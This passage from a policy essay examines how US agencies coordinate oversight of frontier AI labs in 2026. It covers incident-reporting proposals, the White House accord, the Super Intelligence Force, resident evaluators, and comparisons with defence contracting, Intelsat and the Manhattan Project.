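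Labs can fairly object that a government database of ways to make AI agents misbehave would be a valuable target for any foreign intelligence service. Gekker and colleagues say that the sharing system itself must have strong protection. Companies would also worry about giving evidence to prosecutors. Congress could promise that a prompt and honest report will not be the basis for a prosecution or a fine, while leaving officials free to act on evidence they find elsewhere. Congress could also require developers to log what their agents do on outside systems, so that a lab can't avoid the duty to report by not looking for incidents.

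The ROOT CAUSE Act, a milder proposal that House Republicans introduced in November, would create a board inside CISA to study major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. ExecutiveGov reports that the board could not regulate or punish anyone and would need a majority vote to open an investigation. Such a board could have given a fuller public account of the Hugging Face attack, but it would not provide early warnings.

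None of these proposals would require the government to tell the labs anything in return. If companies must report within days, agencies could at least be required to reply within a fixed time, saying whether they have seen the same attacker elsewhere and what the lab should check. When the full answer is classified, a declassified summary would often be enough.

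## Coordination across agencies and proposals for closer integration

A lab that wants a decision from the government first has to find out which part of it can decide. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, while the NSA, part of the same department, kept using the company's Mythos model. The Commerce Department had a testing agreement with Anthropic through CAISI, but in June it imposed the export controls that took two of the company's models off the market. The nuclear-weapons agency helped Anthropic build a safety classifier and later issued stop-work orders against the company's products. On 29 September President Trump signed a safety accord with Anthropic's chief executive, four days after a court upheld the Pentagon's designation.

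Agencies with different jobs can reasonably reach different decisions about the same company. This becomes a problem when one agency's decision undoes another's, as when parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of Commerce's restrictions. Another problem is that no agency can make a promise that binds the others. CAISI could assure a lab that it will keep test results away from contract negotiators, but this would mean little unless the Pentagon had agreed to it.

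Duplication also takes time. If five agencies each wanted two weeks alone with a new model, they would need 70 days, longer than the median gap of 49 days between a leading lab's releases in 2026. If they all tested it at once, the delay would be short, but the few engineers who know the model best would have to answer five sets of questions.

### Mandates, money, staff and turnover

Most of the agencies got their mandates long before a single product could write malicious code, explain a virus and summarise a spy's report, and the same model now falls within all of their jobs. Coordination can be difficult even within one department. The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November 2026, and National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists "deconflicting" among its duties, which means keeping the department's offices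 and federal prosecutors from interfering with each other's work. Those offices should tell the task force before they seek charges in an AI case, but only when it asks them to, "from time to time".

Congress also funds each agency separately, so it rarely weighs spending on testing against spending on computing. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is 4,600 times CAISI's annual $10 million. Data centres cost more than a team of testers, but the ratio still suggests that nobody planned the two budgets together.

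The $46 billion is also not guaranteed. The administration put it in a separate $350 billion package that could pass the Senate with a simple majority, and even the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee called this strategy "risky and uncoordinated". If the outgoing Congress does not approve the money by 3 January, the new Democratic majorities will decide.

Agencies have too few people who understand the models. In December 2025 the government's personnel office launched the US Tech Force, with a goal of hiring about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. The advertised salaries were roughly $150,000 to $200,000, so salaries for the whole corps would total at most about $200 million a year, less than half of one per cent of the infrastructure request.

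The Tech Force may help agencies to build software and use models, but two years is a short time to learn how an agency works, get a top secret clearance and become a good evaluator. Its partners, which include OpenAI, xAI, Google and Nvidia, can lend managers to the programme and recruit its members afterwards, so a young engineer could end up testing a company that she hopes will hire her. The government was also replacing some expertise it had recently given up when the General Services Administration closed 18F in March 2025. 18F was an in-house team that had helped agencies build and buy software for more than a decade.

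Federal AI policy has changed, as have the people working on it. Three days after taking office in January 2025, Trump ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. By the following year, his administration was becoming more cautious. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived changes to its name and leadership, which suggests that a working relationship between technical staff can outlast the policy that created it, provided the staff remain.

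### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* lists the companies as Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Microsoft, which trains its own models and hosts AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, did not sign.

The signatories promised strong internal controls to monitor what their models can do, teams to run those controls, cooperation with independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that, after government officials met company representatives in early December, the companies committed to having the internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year. They aimed for the oversight committee to meet by 31 January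 2027.

These dates give outsiders something to check. But the accord seems to have no legal force, and Trump himself calls it "morally binding". Financial auditors work from accounting standards and can be sued for approving false accounts, but AI auditors have no comparable standards yet, so two of them could examine the same safeguards and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a rule. The accord also does little about fragmentation, because it commits the companies to organise their own supervision and leaves open which agency should read the auditors' findings and what that agency should do about a bad one.

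### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump assigned coordination to the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a lawyer who led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that Clayton has no background in the technology industry. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

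Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Hindustan Times lists Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as outside participants. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department leads the clearinghouse for software flaws.

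At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter and commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risk. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use research, and "model control and accountability". Its scope is much broader than that of the June executive order. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes how the leaders divided the work.

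| Work | Leader | Leader's main job |
|---|---|---|
| Risk study | David Sacks | Outside adviser |
| Carrying out the accord | Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross | Director of National Intelligence; National Cyber Director |
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael | Pentagon technology chief |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Head of the government's personnel office |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

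Kupor is an odd choice for critical infrastructure, since CISA already works with power companies and hospitals, and his experience is in investment and hiring. He was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz before joining the government, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

Michael's role is a bigger problem. He is to design the system labs will use to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards), but he also negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memo that called the company hostile. A lab bargaining with his department may hesitate to report its failures frankly to his committee. The Force could reduce this worry by having labs report to CISA or CAISI and letting Michael's staff see only what they need for defence.

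From the start, the leaders warned labs that they would not accept "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg.

The Force has 120 days to report to Trump. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, or 12 February if counted from the first meeting. The report should cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. According to CNA's summary of the White House account, the group itself was set up for 120 days. If that is accurate, the government's main coordinator could cease to exist at about the time its recommendations need to be carried out.

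### Coordinating bodies in the defence acts

Congress has created some coordinating bodies of its own, mostly inside the Pentagon. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, it told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study how advanced AI may develop, including systems that might match people across most kinds of work, and how the military should adopt and oversee it. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee ends in December 2027.

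The same act called for a team from across the department to write a common framework for assessing AI models. That could keep the CDAO, the services and the intelligence agencies from testing the same model in different ways. But neither the team nor the steering committee can tell Commerce or Energy what to do. The committee's members also have other demanding jobs, so the quality of its work will depend heavily on their staff.

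Congress had not passed the fiscal 2027 act by early December. The Legal 500 described a growing risk that the Pentagon would have to run on a stopgap budget for a full year. Such budgets usually continue existing programmes and bar new ones, so even if the act created a coordinating office, the office might have no money to start work.

Responsibility for AI is also divided among committees in Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker of the House in January, had not ruled out a select panel on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee on AI, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December. Without such a panel, an agency head who wants to merge two testing programmes may need approval from several committees, each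 of which would prefer to keep the programme it oversees.

### A task force without a statute

Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models, told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. Her fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer questioned whether the Force would produce concrete protections or be a public-relations exercise, according to Hindustan Times.

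Trahan's criticism is the more specific of the two. The president can tell executive agencies to share test results or use the same form, and the Force can draw on that authority for as long as he supports it. But the Force cannot by itself impose a duty on a company, give CAISI a larger budget or bind the next president. Trump had said he would model his AI force on the Space Force, but it lacks the statutory basis that Congress gave the Space Force in the defence act for fiscal 2020, and it does not have a budget or thousands of personnel of its own, as the Space Force does.

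Clayton argues that rules for AI should develop through dialogue, much as the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked with the financial industry to find ways to manage risk. He says the Force will examine existing law and consider what Congress could add. In the meantime, the FTC or the Justice Department can act against wrongdoing. He also argues that "the risk of not being first is high", because the country that leads in AI will be better able to deal with its dangers.

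Clayton's comparison with finance is useful, but it supports his critics at least as much as it supports him. Banks talk openly to the Federal Reserve partly because Congress gave the Fed power over them. In 2018 the Fed stopped Wells Fargo from growing until the bank fixed its internal controls. Clayton's group has no such power, and prosecutors usually act after the damage is done. His argument about speed is stronger. The Force held its first meeting 11 days after Trump announced it, while Congress has spent years on AI bills without settling who should oversee the labs. A temporary task force makes much more sense as a way to work out what a permanent body should do than as a substitute for one.

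### A front door and resident evaluators

The most modest permanent solution would be a liaison office. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a single "front door" to the government, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Six labs dealing separately with eight agencies need 48 working relationships, but only 14 if they all go through one office. The office could schedule joint tests, pass questions to the right expert and tell a lab who has authority to decide.

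The office would do little harm to innovation and would help small companies that cannot afford a large staff in Washington. But if it were the only point of contact, a lab in a dispute with the White House might lose access to every agency at once, whereas Anthropic could keep working with the NSA while the Pentagon was trying to exclude it. The office should therefore be an extra route, and agencies should stay free to talk to labs directly.

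Government evaluators could instead work inside the labs. Federal regulators assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks, so Clayton's comparison with finance leads in this direction, though he has not proposed it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. An evaluator based at a lab could watch a model's abilities change during training and see how the company's own staff use it, months before pre-release testing. Agencies could also rely on the evaluator's findings instead of each sending a team.

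Placing ten evaluators at each of six labs would take 60 people and cost $12 million a year at the Tech Force's top salary. That is more than CAISI's whole budget but little by Pentagon standards. Finding 60 people with the right skills would be harder than paying them.

Bank supervision shows that having supervisors present does not guarantee that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not done enough to get them fixed quickly. Evaluators who spend years among a lab's staff may also adopt the staff's point of view. To reduce this risk, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one site. AI evaluators would need a similar limit, probably a shorter one.

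Giving an evaluator broad access to a lab's systems also puts privacy at risk, because she could read customers' conversations. If she worked for an intelligence agency, this might get around the need for a warrant. Her access should cover models, test logs and safety records but exclude customer data. It would also be safer if her employer did not buy models or use them for spying.

### Labs as defence contractors

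Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a widely read 2024 essay that the labs might come to work with the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon. A lab would stay private but accept strict security, staff vetting, inspections and a duty to keep supplying the military. Trump has already imposed some of these conditions on the labs' government work through NSPM-11.

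OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework suggests a gentler version. It combines evaluations for severe risks, third-party audits and a "procurement gate" that would link government purchases to such requirements. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) objects that the blueprint "reads as a list of obligations" when it is a sequence with unstated prerequisites. The objection is sound, because officials cannot fairly reject a company for failing an audit until someone has written the tests and trained the auditors.

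If its steps were taken in the right sequence, this model would replace sudden orders with conditions that a lab could read in advance, and would protect model weights better than voluntary promises do. However, the Pentagon has less leverage over labs than over defence manufacturers. The Pentagon and the foreign governments it approves are the only customers for a fighter jet, so the manufacturer has to accept the Pentagon's rules, and the price of the jet covers the cost of following them. A lab earns nearly all its money from other customers. If the rules became too expensive, it could put its military work in a small subsidiary and leave its main research outside them, or stop selling to the Pentagon.

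The defence industry's history also suggests that competition among AI contractors could shrink. The Pentagon counted 51 prime contractors in aerospace and defence in the 1990s and five by 2022. It had encouraged mergers after the Cold War, so regulation was not the main cause, but the cost of compliance makes it harder for newcomers to replace the firms that disappear. Five AI contractors could become too important to punish and very good at lobbying for rules that suit them. A contractor that depended on military orders would also find it harder to refuse uses such as mass surveillance.

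### An allied public-private partnership

Allies could share the cost and control, as in Belfield's plan to train models jointly at secure sites. Existing companies could build the models, while the governments pay for secure computing and agree on how the models are tested and used. Such a project could draw on researchers from the partner countries and would make the allies less dependent on decisions made in Washington, such as the June export controls.

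Satellite communications offer a closer precedent than most weapons programmes, because private investors, public directors and foreign partners ran a strategic technology together. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with 15 directors, three of whom the president appointed. Two years later Comsat joined other countries' telecommunications bodies in Intelsat, a consortium that built a global satellite network. Comsat started with about 61 per cent of Intelsat's shares, which gave the United States the most influence but still left the other members a reason to stay.

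But satellites were easier to share than AI models, because partners could use an Intelsat satellite to carry telephone calls without receiving a copy of it, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights has the model. Adding partners would also give spies more targets and allow more governments to delay a release. Citizens might lose some protection if one country's agency asked another's to run a search that the first country's law forbade. The other members would also need to believe that the United States would not cut them off after an election, which is hard to promise when a president can leave the agreement.

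### A government-led project

The boldest proposal is for the government itself to direct how the most advanced models are built. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. A single project would end most of the fragmentation, because one organisation would hold the models, the secrets and the legal authority. It could also slow down for a safety test without losing ground to an American competitor.

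The original Manhattan Project relied on companies and universities as well as the government. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. The project also depended on foreigners. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, and today's clearance rules would probably keep him out of the most secret work.

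The differences between the Manhattan Project and an AI project matter more than the similarities. The wartime scientists were building a bomb and could tell whether they had succeeded, but an AI project has no such end point because each model can lead to a better one. Hospitals, banks and programmers also already use frontier models every day, whereas the bomb had only one customer. If the government moved the best researchers and chips into a closed project, those users might wait years for improvements, and fewer competing teams would be able to notice when one approach had failed.

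Trump's Genesis Mission is an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI. In the November 2025 order that launched it, he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but its structure is different. Nextgov's *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission* (2025) reports that 24 companies signed on to work with the national laboratories on a shared platform for scientific research. The companies keep their own businesses and models, which makes the programme much closer to a partnership than the Manhattan Project was. It is also a more realistic guide to what the government can organise now.

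Secrecy would make a government-led AI project hard to control. In the 1940s, only a few members of Congress knew they were funding an atomic bomb, and Harry Truman did not learn the details until he became president. About 70 scientists signed a petition in July 1945 urging restraint in the bomb's use, but it did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. Despite the secrecy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the design. A president who controlled the only frontier AI project could use it for surveillance or propaganda at home, and the people best placed to object would be sworn to secrecy. The project might also provoke foreign governments. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors argued in 2025 that an open American push for superintelligence would invite rivals to sabotage it.

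A president would probably need authorization from Congress to take over an AI lab. In 1952, Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that the Korean War made it urgent. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without legislation.
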